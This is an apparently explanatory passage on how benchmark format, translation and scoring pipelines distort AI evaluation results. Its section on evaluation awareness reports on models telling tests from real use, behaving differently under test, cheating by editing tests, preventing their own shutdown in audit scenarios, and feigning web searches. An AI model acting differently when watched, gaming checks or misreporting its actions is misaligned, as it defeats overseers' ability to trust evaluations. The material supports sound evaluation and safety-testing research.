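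They also added city names as extra wrong options to WMDP-Bio. Going from four options to ten lowered accuracy by 9% to 13% in relative terms, even though anyone who knows biology would rule out "Kyoto" as the name of a body part. Guessing among more options can't explain the whole drop. If a model could answer 75% of the questions without guessing and chose at random among all the options for the rest, the change from four options to ten would lower its accuracy by less than 5%.

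Harder formats can separate strong models that all score near the top of an old benchmark. But changing the format presumably didn't change how much biology the models knew, so their lower scores on WMDP-Bio understate their knowledge.

### Removing the options altogether

Testers can remove option cues by not showing the options. In *answer matching*, the model sees only the question and replies in its own words. A second model, the matcher, then compares the reply with the reference answer. This is easier than judging, without a reference answer, whether the reply is true.

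Chandak and colleagues compared several methods of evaluating Qwen2.5-7B on difficult questions from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They chose MATH because a program can check the free answers exactly. The table shows how well each method's verdicts agreed with the program's, measured by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

| Method | Agreement (π) |
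|---|---|
| Answer matching by Qwen3, with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| The tested model marks each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

Most disagreements for ordinary multiple choice were on questions where the model picked the right option but couldn't produce the answer unaided. Marking each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its low π shows that the answers counted as correct were often on different questions.

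The low figures show that a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to what a model can produce by itself, which is what most users need. They don't prove that multiple choice is bad for every purpose. The comparison uses free answers as the truth, so a method that measures recognition will agree less well by design.

The method also did well on questions with answers in ordinary language. Chandak and colleagues had people mark 800 replies from four models on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and the hardest part of GPQA. Recent matchers agreed with the human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. Accuracy on the GPQA questions fell by over 20% compared with multiple choice, and the best model scored 60%. Several of OpenAI's models moved up the rankings, while some open-weight models fell.

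The conversion also changed the mix of questions. In many multiple-choice questions, the options show what kind of answer the examiner wants. Without them, "What does a kitchen scale do?" has many correct answers. The researchers kept only questions that both human markers considered specific enough and that had a single correct answer. This removed more than half of the questions and shifted the test towards science and mathematics. They measured the fall in accuracy only on the remaining questions, so the change in subjects can't explain it. But the converted benchmark no longer covers what the original did.

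A tester who skips this step will introduce meaning errors by marking good answers wrong because they differ from the one in the key. The matcher can also accept bad answers. A model might give a vague reply, or several answers at once, which raises the chance of a match. Chandak and colleagues didn't test this, but they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that a high score in answer matching alone would raise suspicion.

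### Keeping the options but removing the letters

Nowak and colleagues tried a compromise that avoids ambiguous questions. The options stay visible, but with dashes instead of letters, and the model must write out its choice in full. A small model that measures sentence similarity then finds the option closest to that answer.

To show how the answer letters affect scores, the researchers built a test from random words. Each question is a meaningless string with four meaningless options, one arbitrarily chosen as correct, so an unbiased model should score 25%. The prompt also contains five solved examples. When the correct option was always in the same position in the examples and the test question, all 13 open-weight models averaged at least 40% with the usual letters, and some exceeded 95%. The models were copying the pattern from the examples. When dashes replaced the letters and the models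 answered with the full text of an option, eight of the 13 fell to about 25%, though Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B stayed well above it.

This arrangement was deliberately extreme. When the position of the correct option varied at random, all the models scored about 25% even with letters. A benchmark with well-shuffled answers should therefore leak little in this way.

On five real benchmarks, the new format reduced the variance in accuracy between different option orders to about a third on average, with only a small loss of accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, variance hardly changed. The format doesn't change the content of the options, so a model can still pick the longest one or the odd one out. The similarity model could also cause new errors when the tested model doesn't copy its choice exactly and two options differ only by a "not" or a number.

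### Calculating the answer

For numerical problems, testers can ask the model to write a program that calculates the answer. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 atmospheric science problems in two forms. The models chose from four options in the first form, and in the second they saw no options and wrote a program, which the researchers ran.

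A program's answer might be wrong only because of rounding, so the comparison below accepts any result within 20% of the key. The researchers also adjusted the multiple-choice accuracy *p* for lucky guesses:

adjusted accuracy = (*p* − ¼) ÷ (1 − ¼)

| Model | Multiple choice | Adjusted for guessing | Program | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 points |
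| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 points |

The replies show how options let a model answer correctly despite a failed calculation. A model often reached the same wrong number in both formats, but in multiple choice it then picked the nearest option, sometimes after remarking that its own result wasn't on the list. Some problems also ask for several quantities. In multiple choice, a model got credit for all of them by choosing the correct letter, even when its program got one wrong.

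Part of the gap came from errors in the answer key. The problems were variations on 67 templates, and Ran and colleagues judged 19 of these defective. Removing them raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points for programs but by only 2 to 6 points for multiple choice. When the key is wrong, a correct program almost always fails, but a model choosing among four options may still pick the one marked correct. Multiple choice had therefore hidden many of the faults in the source. After the defective templates were removed, the gap was still 12 to 27 points across all six models compared.

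A model that is poor at programming would fail a science problem that requires a program, even if it could solve it in prose. Ran and colleagues checked for this effect on their own set of 436 problems, which models answered either with a program or in prose. For models that can program, the two scores differed by no more than about 3 points, so programming skill explains little of the gap for the stronger models. It probably explains some of the gap for the weakest ones.

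## When the format tells a model it is being tested

Lettered options can give away the answer, and they can also suggest to a model that it is being tested. Someone baking a cake might ask a chatbot what to weigh flour with, but probably wouldn't list four choices labelled A to D. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than used. A model with this ability could refuse harmful requests more often in a safety test than in real use, or hide a dangerous skill that the testers are looking for.

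A transformation pipeline can make an item look like a test, which makes the model's reply a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. Researchers who study evaluation awareness can also overestimate it, because a model may recognise the layout of a benchmark without inferring anything about why someone is asking.

### How well models pick out tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. Needham's team asked nine frontier models to sort transcripts from a collection of 1,000 into evaluations and real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83, and 0.95 on agent tasks. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

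Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and an updated set of 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each closed family scored highest. The team chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, because a question that works well on one model can do little better than chance on another. Needham's fixed set of questions understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08.

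Models can evidently separate the two collections, but these figures don't show how, because the transcripts differ in subject and layout as well as origin. Even among real conversations, the style of the model that wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in how test-like a conversation seemed.

### Layout or purpose

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated layout from purpose by crossing them. The study used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. The probe gives each number a weight and turns the sum into a probability:

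Pr(evaluation) = σ(w·a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations at the last token of the prompt, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The model was Llama 3.1 8B.

Earlier studies usually trained such probes on benchmark items and chat messages, which differ in both purpose and layout. Devbunova trained one probe this way and another on all four combinations of purpose and layout. The last two columns show the share of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation".

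| Prompts | Purpose | Layout | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K items | Test | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue test | Test | Conversation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests to a chatbot | Ordinary use | Conversation | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similar requests rewritten as benchmark items | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

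The usual probe followed the layout in every row. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark items and chat requests used in training. Formality doesn't explain it either. When a language model rewrote the requests in an academic tone but left them as free text, the probe labelled almost none of them "evaluation".

The rewriting step introduced its own artifact because DeepSeek-V3, which turned the requests into benchmark items, sometimes filled in the answers as well. The probe labelled only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation" when these answers were present, but 94% to 95% after Devbunova removed them. The leaked answers had hidden part of the effect, perhaps because the probe reads the last token, where a filled-in answer would appear.

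The 94.5% shows that the probe relies on format, which isn't necessarily a mistake. A person who saw a request with four lettered options would also guess that it came from a test. "Ordinary use" in the table describes where the request originally came from, and the rewriting removed much of the evidence for that.

The second probe's success is also hard to interpret. Devbunova tested it on new items from the same four sources it had trained on, so it may have learned to recognise those sources. It labelled every opening line from MuTual correctly, even though such lines contain little to mark them as tests. Neither probe labelled any request from AdvBench or HarmBench "evaluation". This suggests that the probes did not detect a general notion of being tested, though many of those requests resemble what a malicious user might type. The study covers one small model and uses convenient stand-ins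 for both kinds of context, as Devbunova acknowledges.

### Evidence for something beyond layout

Dependence on layout also appears in other models, and in their answers as well as in probes. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Devbunova's four groups of prompts to test the answers of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B had scored 0.676 on chat transcripts from Needham's collection, but fell to 0.508 when layout no longer matched purpose. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491.

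Probes did much better in another experiment by Nayan and colleagues, who reworded a dataset's questions about whether a model is under its developer's oversight. Gemma's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8% on these questions, but a probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98. They conclude that the model keeps an internal record of the context even when its answers are wrong. The probe clearly doesn't depend on exact wording. But the rewordings were meant to preserve content, so a probe that had learned to recognise typical subjects would also have scored well. The experiment didn't vary layout and purpose independently, so it doesn't answer Devbunova's objection.

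Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, avoided the problem when they built their probe. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts that matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in a pair might say that the model is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The probe direction is the average difference in activations:

v = (1/16) Σᵢ [a(real useᵢ) − a(evaluationᵢ)]

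A prompt's score is the projection of its activations onto this direction. In six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the scores separated real chat messages from items in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

Benchmark layout can't have produced this direction, so the result is better evidence that the model represents testing than the usual probe provides. The evidence is still limited, partly because the 16 pairs name the context outright, which real tests seldom do. MASK items and chat messages also differ in topic, style and length, so the direction may separate them for reasons unrelated to testing. Choosing the best of many layers also makes the result look stronger than it is, since some layers scored below chance.

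The probe scores barely predicted which prompts would make a model talk about being tested. A judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies, and the correlation between the probe's scores and the judge's never exceeded 0.19. For four of the six models, a random direction predicted the judge's scores just as well. Yet adding the evaluation side of the probe's direction to Qwen3-8B's activations raised the judge's score by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the direction can make a model talk about being tested.

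Different measures may capture different things. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across their models and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. A model's ability to spot tests in chat transcripts did not predict its ability to spot them when layout and purpose varied independently.

Layout may also have influenced the results behind an earlier warning about safety tests. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied a probe to Llama 3.3 70B, which classed between 37% and 100% of the prompts in each of four sets of deception tests as test-like. The probe did better than classifiers based on prompt length or special characters. But the prompts it classed as test-like often had more formatting, and they included some real users' maths questions.

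Any cue that changes a model's behaviour distorts the score, whether or not the model has a concept of testing, but the remedy depends on what the model is responding to. Rewriting the item as an ordinary request may remove a cue in the layout, but new formatting will not help if the model infers a test from an implausible situation.

### Whether test-like wording changes behaviour

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks with exam-like and ordinary instructions. They ran 50 arithmetic prompts per condition. Exam-like wording lengthened the reasoning by about 300 to 360 characters and lowered the share of replies that contained only the answer by at least 40 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points at the medium reasoning setting and 12 at the high one.

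Most of that change in style can be explained without evaluation awareness. The exam-like prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the ordinary ones asked for the answer alone, so the model may just have followed instructions. Similarly, in the code-repair task at the high setting, exam-like wording raised the share of replies in the required format by 26 percentage points but didn't raise the share that passed the checks on the repair itself. That comparison had only 19 items per condition. A version with exam-like headings in Urdu had 24, and accuracy rose by two items at one setting and fell by three at the other.

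A cleaner comparison keeps the request the same and changes only what the prompt says about the model's situation. Nayan and colleagues tested 35 models this way on harmful requests from HarmBench. According to a judge, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, which fits the worry that models behave better under test. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real, so both statements may just make models more cautious. The differences were much smaller when a program scored the responses by looking for keywords, with all three rates between 17% and 18%.

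These experiments show that wording about a test can change a model's replies, but not that the model first concluded it was being tested and then adjusted its behaviour. More direct evidence comes from frontier models, which sometimes mention the test themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially in odd scenarios. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI write that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

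### Making simulated scenarios realistic

Anthropic responded to the Sonnet 4.5 result by calling for more realistic scenarios. It generates them mainly with Petri, an open-source program launched in October 2025, which it has used to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Testers write a short brief for an *auditor* model, which plays the user and simulates the tested model's surroundings, including tool results. A judge then scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception.

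Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. The team also rewrote the briefs, adding details such as specific names and places. Together, the two changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. The classifier alone produced a drop of 37.2%, and the new briefs alone produced a drop of 21.7%. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to fall too but has no concrete evidence of how much.

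Some cues that reveal a test can't be removed. For example, a scenario about misuse of power must give the model unusual power, even if that looks suspicious. Anthropic therefore distinguishes cues that are part of the task from avoidable ones in the environment, such as tools that return inconsistent results.

Greater realism can also weaken a test. Several models took less unprompted initiative in the revised scenarios, which would normally count as better behaviour. But when Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had apparently missed or ignored the opportunity to misbehave, because it now came later and among mundane material. If a model never notices the opportunity, its good score is little evidence of whether it would resist.

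Counting how often a model says it is being tested misses any model that recognises a test but doesn't say so. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a different measure, the *realism win rate*. A judge sees a simulated transcript beside a real one and picks which is the test. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the simulation for the real transcript, so 50% means the judge can't tell them apart.

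The researchers tried this on scenarios in which a coding assistant faces an impossible software test and might cheat by changing the test. The win rate rose from 4.6% with standard Petri to 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly in the more realistic scenarios. This is mildly reassuring about the earlier results, but the judge still identified most of the simulations, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain that nobody is testing it.

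Real materials helped much less when the situation was strange. In a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero when real materials were added. Rewriting the brief alone raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials as well raised it only to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a similar limit in chat. More natural individual prompts did not make whole conversations more convincing, apparently because the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversation still made them look like tests.

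The win rate also depends on the real transcripts used for comparison. Kissane and colleagues had 25 to 30 in each set, and one set came entirely from the first author's coding sessions. With such a set, a judge can identify the test by always choosing the more dangerous situation. When the researchers compared real conversations with one another, Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the harmful ones as tests. A scenario can therefore have a low win rate because it is harmful, even if its details are convincing.

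### Starting from real conversations

Developers with many users can build tests from real conversations instead of invented scenarios. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take a real conversation with identifying details removed, cut it off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. They then count misbehaviour in the replies to forecast how common it will be after release.

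To check realism, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests. A separate monitor checked the model's working for *metagaming*, which means reasoning about the oversight process.

| Transcripts | Classed as tests | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.08% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.06% |
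| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

The first two rows match closely partly because both kinds of transcript begin with a real user's words. The AIME row shows how much the ability to recognise a test can differ from the tendency to think about it unprompted. The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved schoolwork or users trying out the model, which are hard for any method to distinguish from tests.

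Even with realistic prompts, some forecasts were inaccurate. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But across all 20 kinds tracked for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate on average than assuming no change. Its largest error was in predicting how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. This was 21 times as common after release as predicted, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

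Real environments are harder to copy when testing agents, because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools for OpenAI staff's coding tasks. At first, a judge mistook the simulation for the real run in 11.6% of pairs. When the simulator had access to the original conversation, the matching version of the code, past tool results and read-only network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge, so a different judge might find flaws this one missed.

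The method needs developers' private data, though simulations based on WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, still gave rough forecasts. Rare harms are a harder problem because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million, so testers still have to construct scenarios for it.

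## Comparisons that detect a pipeline effect

Researchers found most of the artifacts described so far by comparing two results that should have matched. A tester can't tell from a single score whether a pipeline changed it. The tester needs a *control*, a second run that differs from the first in one known respect.

### Runs in which nothing should change

The easiest control is to run a model again on the same items with the same prompt, settings and scoring, so that any difference in the results is noise. The study of harmful requests in five forms used this control for two of its models. Repeats matter most when the tester has picked out items that a model failed, as in the Chinese rewriting experiment. They don't reveal faults that recur on every run, such as a parser reading the French "2.000" as 2.

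Another control is to run the pipeline with no intended change to the items. The tester asks the rewriting model to copy each item word for word, then sends the copies through the same quality gates, template and parser as the real rewrites. The copies should get the same results as the originals, apart from noise. This control would probably have exposed the doubled option labels in the Chinese experiment. The study that translated parts of harmful requests included a similar control, an all-English version that exposed the faulty intent check. A copying run can't reveal errors that arise only when a step changes the text; for example, a model that copies "scale" correctly may still translate it as "ladder".

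### Keys, labels and parsers

Before any model takes the test, a program can check that each answer key points to an existing option, that no option repeats or carries a remark such as "(CORRECT)", and that the numbers match those in the source. An inverted key passes all these checks because it is well formed. Strong models scoring far below chance will reveal it in a knowledge test, but in a test of tendencies somebody has to read a few items beside their keys to find it.

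Testers can also check the parser without running a model. For each item, they write a correct reply in several natural forms and an incorrect reply, then confirm that the scorer accepts all the correct forms and rejects the incorrect reply. This exposes the "2.000" fault if the French replies follow French conventions, but it won't catch problems with forms the testers didn't think to include.

Once models have answered, the tester should compare the *parse rate*, the share of replies in which the parser finds a valid answer, across models, languages and versions. A low rate can signal a pipeline effect, as GLM-4.5's 34% did in the Chinese experiment. But a parser that misreads 2,000 as 2 still counts as finding a valid answer, so a high parse rate doesn't show that the answers were read correctly.

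Scoring the same replies under a strict rule and a lenient one isolates the effect of the scoring rule. *GANDR* (2026), a study of systems that answer legal questions with citations, did this for four comparison systems and found that the strict rule lowered their scores by 17.3 to 36.8 points. Some of the difference came from formatting, since one system often reached the right legal outcome but put its citations in the wrong kind of brackets. But the system with the largest drop mostly invented labels for legal rules, which is a real failure, so testers can't treat the whole difference between two scoring rules as parser error.

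Evaluators have to read some of the replies. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for research agents, one model lost credit for a correct refusal because its wording didn't match the grader's text pattern. Another diagnosed a problem correctly but left out the section headings that the grader expected. Both replies looked like ordinary failures in the scores.

### Changing who made the items

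Testers can find out how much a score depends on the translator by having a second translator work from the same source items while keeping the models, language and scoring the same. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) did this with 25 models and two benchmarks, the reading test Belebele and the inference test XNLI. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | English original | Human translation | Language-model translation |
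|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8 | 94.1 | 97.7 |
| XNLI | 91.2 | 81.2 | 87.1 |

Models scored higher on the language model's translation in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. Changing the translator reduced the gap with English from 4.7 points to 1.1 on Belebele and from 10.0 to 4.1 on XNLI. More than half of the apparent language gap therefore depended on the translator.

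The comparison doesn't show which translation is better. The paper suggests that the language model's translation stayed close to the English, which made it easier for models than human writing. If so, the new version hides a real weakness in the models. But the human translations may contain errors, as MGSM's did, and XNLI's also lost word overlap. Bilingual readers could help settle this by examining the items whose results differ between versions.

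Two translators can also make the same mistake. If both use *échelle* for a kitchen scale, the scores will agree even though the item is broken. Agreement between two models from the same family is therefore less informative than agreement between unrelated translators. The same applies to models that generate test items.

A *human-made subset* gives the tester a comparison from outside the machine pipeline. When people work from the same source items, the subject matter stays fixed. The 250 human-translated problems in the Greek study were not matched in this way, but they were enough to show a reversed ranking. People have to produce every part of the item, however. In HellaSwag, people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. Balepur and colleagues tested three benchmarks in 2024 and found HellaSwag the easiest to answer from the options alone, with LLaMA-2 70B scoring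 58.5%. They suspect that the right answers had a recognisable style, and advise writing all the options in the same way. A team that repairs only the right answers by hand could create the same cue.

Native items have no source text, so comparing them with translated items can reveal effects common to every translation, such as sentence structure carried over from English. The two sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so native items are better for checking a ranking than for measuring a gap in scores.

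### Separating format from content

Some comparisons change layout and content together. A tester can separate their effects by putting both kinds of content into both layouts and comparing all four groups. The probe study of evaluation awareness did this with test items and ordinary requests.

The four groups also show whether layout affects all content equally. Suppose lettered options lower a model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 80% to 60% but leave its refusal rate for harmless requests at 5%. The average effect would be a 10-point drop, which is wrong for both kinds of request.

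This design can't remove artifacts of the conversion, such as the answers that the rewriting model filled in during the probe study. The number of versions also doubles with each added two-way factor, so testers usually have to choose the one or two factors they suspect most.

### Telling source from transformed items

A transformation may leave traces that human readers miss. The tester can look for them by training a classifier to tell source items from transformed ones, then testing it on items it hasn't seen. All versions of an item must be in the same set, either training or test, or the classifier may just recognise the item. The audit of model-written evaluations found such traces with a classifier.

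High classifier accuracy shows that the sets differ, but the difference may be in topic, and it may not affect the models' answers. Accuracy near chance shows only that this classifier found no difference. Translations have to be compared with native text in the same language, since any classifier can tell French from English. But native text covers different subjects, so the classifier may be detecting topic rather than translation.

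A trace does more harm when it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Testers can also check for this by training a classifier on the answer options with the questions removed.

### Removing part of the input

The choice-only test is one example of a *partial-input test*, which hides part of each item to see whether the rest gives the answer away. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the usual procedure:

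1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test item down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training items.
4. Test it on the reduced test items.

Testers can ask a large language model for an answer instead of training a classifier. This is quicker, but it may miss cues that a trained classifier finds, as the results on GoldenSwag showed.

A comparison that withholds part of each test item can keep very little of it. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined benchmarks in which a model reads the record of an agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. On some of them, a rule that ignored the text and always chose the last step was almost always right, because the labels were faulty. The researchers could confirm a decisive step by replaying the run in only 11.1% of failures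 on τ-bench, a customer-service test. In the other failures, the label usually marked where the agent gave up. When the researchers counted only the confirmed steps, guessing by position did little better than chance.

#### Passing does not show that an item is clean

Feng and colleagues built two versions of SNLI, a set of sentence pairs like those in XNLI, to show how a partial-input test can miss an obvious cue. In one, they made three copies of every item and replaced the premises with the words "Entailment", "Neutral" and "Contradiction", each matching the correct label for its copy. A model given the full item can read the answer from the premise, but a model given only the hypothesis can only guess, because the same sentence appears with three different labels.

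Testing the premise alone would catch that trick, so for the other version they hid the label in a pair of code words, one in each sentence. Word A in the premise meant entailment if the hypothesis contained B, contradiction if it contained F, and neutral if it contained D. The label can always be worked out from the two sentences together, but not from either one alone.

Feng and colleagues then looked for a similar pattern in the real SNLI. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for the full input. The extra word eliminated a net 15% of the hypothesis-only errors (4.5 ÷ 29.9). The word "camera" led the classifier to reject "The young boy is crying", apparently because people in the training examples smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because one noun shouldn't be enough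 to determine the answer. A person might make the same guess, so the cue is hard to separate from ordinary knowledge, but the hypothesis-only test missed the pattern regardless.

#### Failing does not show that models use the cue

A model that could answer from half of the input may still use all of it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They picked items that a partial-input model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, left the sentence with the suspected cue unchanged, and edited its context so that a different label became correct. One premise had a girl walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The edited premise has her riding the ox through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis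 true. A model that relied on the hypothesis would repeat its old answer.

The test had 600 edited items, covering eight kinds of label change. RoBERTa scored at least 75% on seven of them, so it was using the context. On the eighth, from neutral to entailment, it scored only 42%. Srikanth and Rudinger overlook this result when they describe the accuracy as consistently above 70%. That part of the test had only 50 items of each kind, and these edits may have been harder, but RoBERTa may also have relied on the cue instead of the context. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this kind of test to other tasks and found that reliance on partial cues varies with the task and the data.

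Large language models complicate these comparisons because they can use real knowledge to answer from part of an item. In a 2024 study, Balepur and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes of success on partial items. To test for memory, they showed models the question with four copies of the right answer, or with blank options. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could then beat the baseline, and hardly any did. This rules out simple recall of the letter, but a model trained on shuffled options could have memorised the answer itself and still failed to beat the baseline. On ARC and MMLU, models also scored lower when they judged each option separately than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that they compare options.

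In their 2025 study of reasoning models, Balepur and colleagues compared scores on full items with scores when models saw only the answer options. On a set of graduate-level questions, three models scored about the same either way when they answered without reasoning first. A near-zero gap like this is worrying because the full score may come from the options alone. The gap widened when the models reasoned first, so the same items then gave better evidence of ability.

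#### What to do with a failed test

The dispute concerns two decisions that need different evidence. An item writer can act on a failed partial-input test alone, because a suspicious item is worth reading even if current models don't exploit it. One science question in the 2025 study asked which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and offered a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the answer options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. The researchers removed this shortcut by replacing the engine with a gas stove.

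To find out whether a model's score is inflated, an evaluator needs to test whether the model follows the cue when it sees the whole item. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes such a test for judges that locate errors in an agent's record. The tester moves the cue and leaves the error where it was, so a changed verdict must come from the cue. For multiple choice, the tester would lengthen a wrong option without changing its meaning and see whether the model switches to it. A person should check these edits, since they also transform the items.

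### How educational testers translate exams

Educational testers have compared people across languages for decades. The International Test Commission began drafting guidelines for adapting tests in 1994, published them in 2005 and released a second edition in 2017 (*International Test Commission guidelines for test adaptation*). The second edition has 18 guidelines in six categories (INS, *ITC Guidelines Neuropsychology Application*, 2024).

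Translating PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, takes a lot of work. The 2025 edition has data from 91 countries and economies, according to the OECD's *Reader's guide*. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Technical Standards* require two independent translations of each new item, followed by *reconciliation* into a single version. In the 2022 edition, a third person reconciled the translations, which could start from separate English and French source texts, according to the OECD's account of quality assurance. Each country records any deliberate change, such as a local name or unit. Independent verifiers compare the result with the source, and a translation referee reviews their recommendations. The scoring guides are also translated and verified.

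Under the standards, an equivalent translation must have the same meaning and amount of information as the source, use a similar register, and keep the source's "reference chains, matches and patterns". The last requirement covers the shared words that XNLI lost in translation.

Before the main test, a field trial collects about 200 student responses per item in each country's largest test language. Statisticians then look for items with unusual results in one group.

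### Items that behave differently for equally able groups

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. To detect DIF, the tester first has to match people by ability, because a group's lower average may just reflect lower ability.

The Mantel-Haenszel method does this by sorting people into bands by total score. Suppose students take the flour item in English or in a faulty French translation, with these results:

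| Total score on the test | English: right | English: wrong | French: right | French: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| High | 80 | 20 | 53 | 47 |

For each band *k*, let *a* and *b* be the numbers right and wrong in English, *c* and *d* the numbers right and wrong in French, and *n* the total. The method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

α = Σₖ (*a*ₖ*d*ₖ / *n*ₖ) ÷ Σₖ (*b*ₖ*c*ₖ / *n*ₖ)

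Here α = 39.8 ÷ 11.3, or about 3.5. A value of 1 would mean no difference. Among students with similar totals, the odds of a correct answer are about 3.5 times as high in English as in French, so a bilingual reader should look at the French version.

PISA uses a related statistical model and usually gives an item a separate difficulty value in any country or language group where the common value doesn't fit. The item still helps to measure students within that group but no longer links the group to the others. The OECD's *Are PISA mathematics scores comparable across countries and languages?* reports that in 115 of 125 groups, more than 85% of the 2022 mathematics items kept the common values. In Viet Nam's reading test, about 40% of the 87 items needed their own values, too many for a strong link to the international scale.

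DIF analysis misses damage that affects all items equally. If every French item became harder by the same amount, French students' total scores would fall. The method would then match them with less able English-speaking students, so no single item would stand out.

### What carries over to AI models

Independent translation, reconciliation, a record of deliberate changes and a verified scoring guide all suit AI benchmarks. The main obstacle is cost. A team could save money by using two language models as the translators, but the models may share the tendencies and errors that independent translation is supposed to expose.

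AI testers also have an advantage over PISA, because they can compare a model with itself. A model without memory between runs can answer both the English and French versions of an item afresh. A student who has solved the item in English will remember it in French, so PISA has to compare different students.

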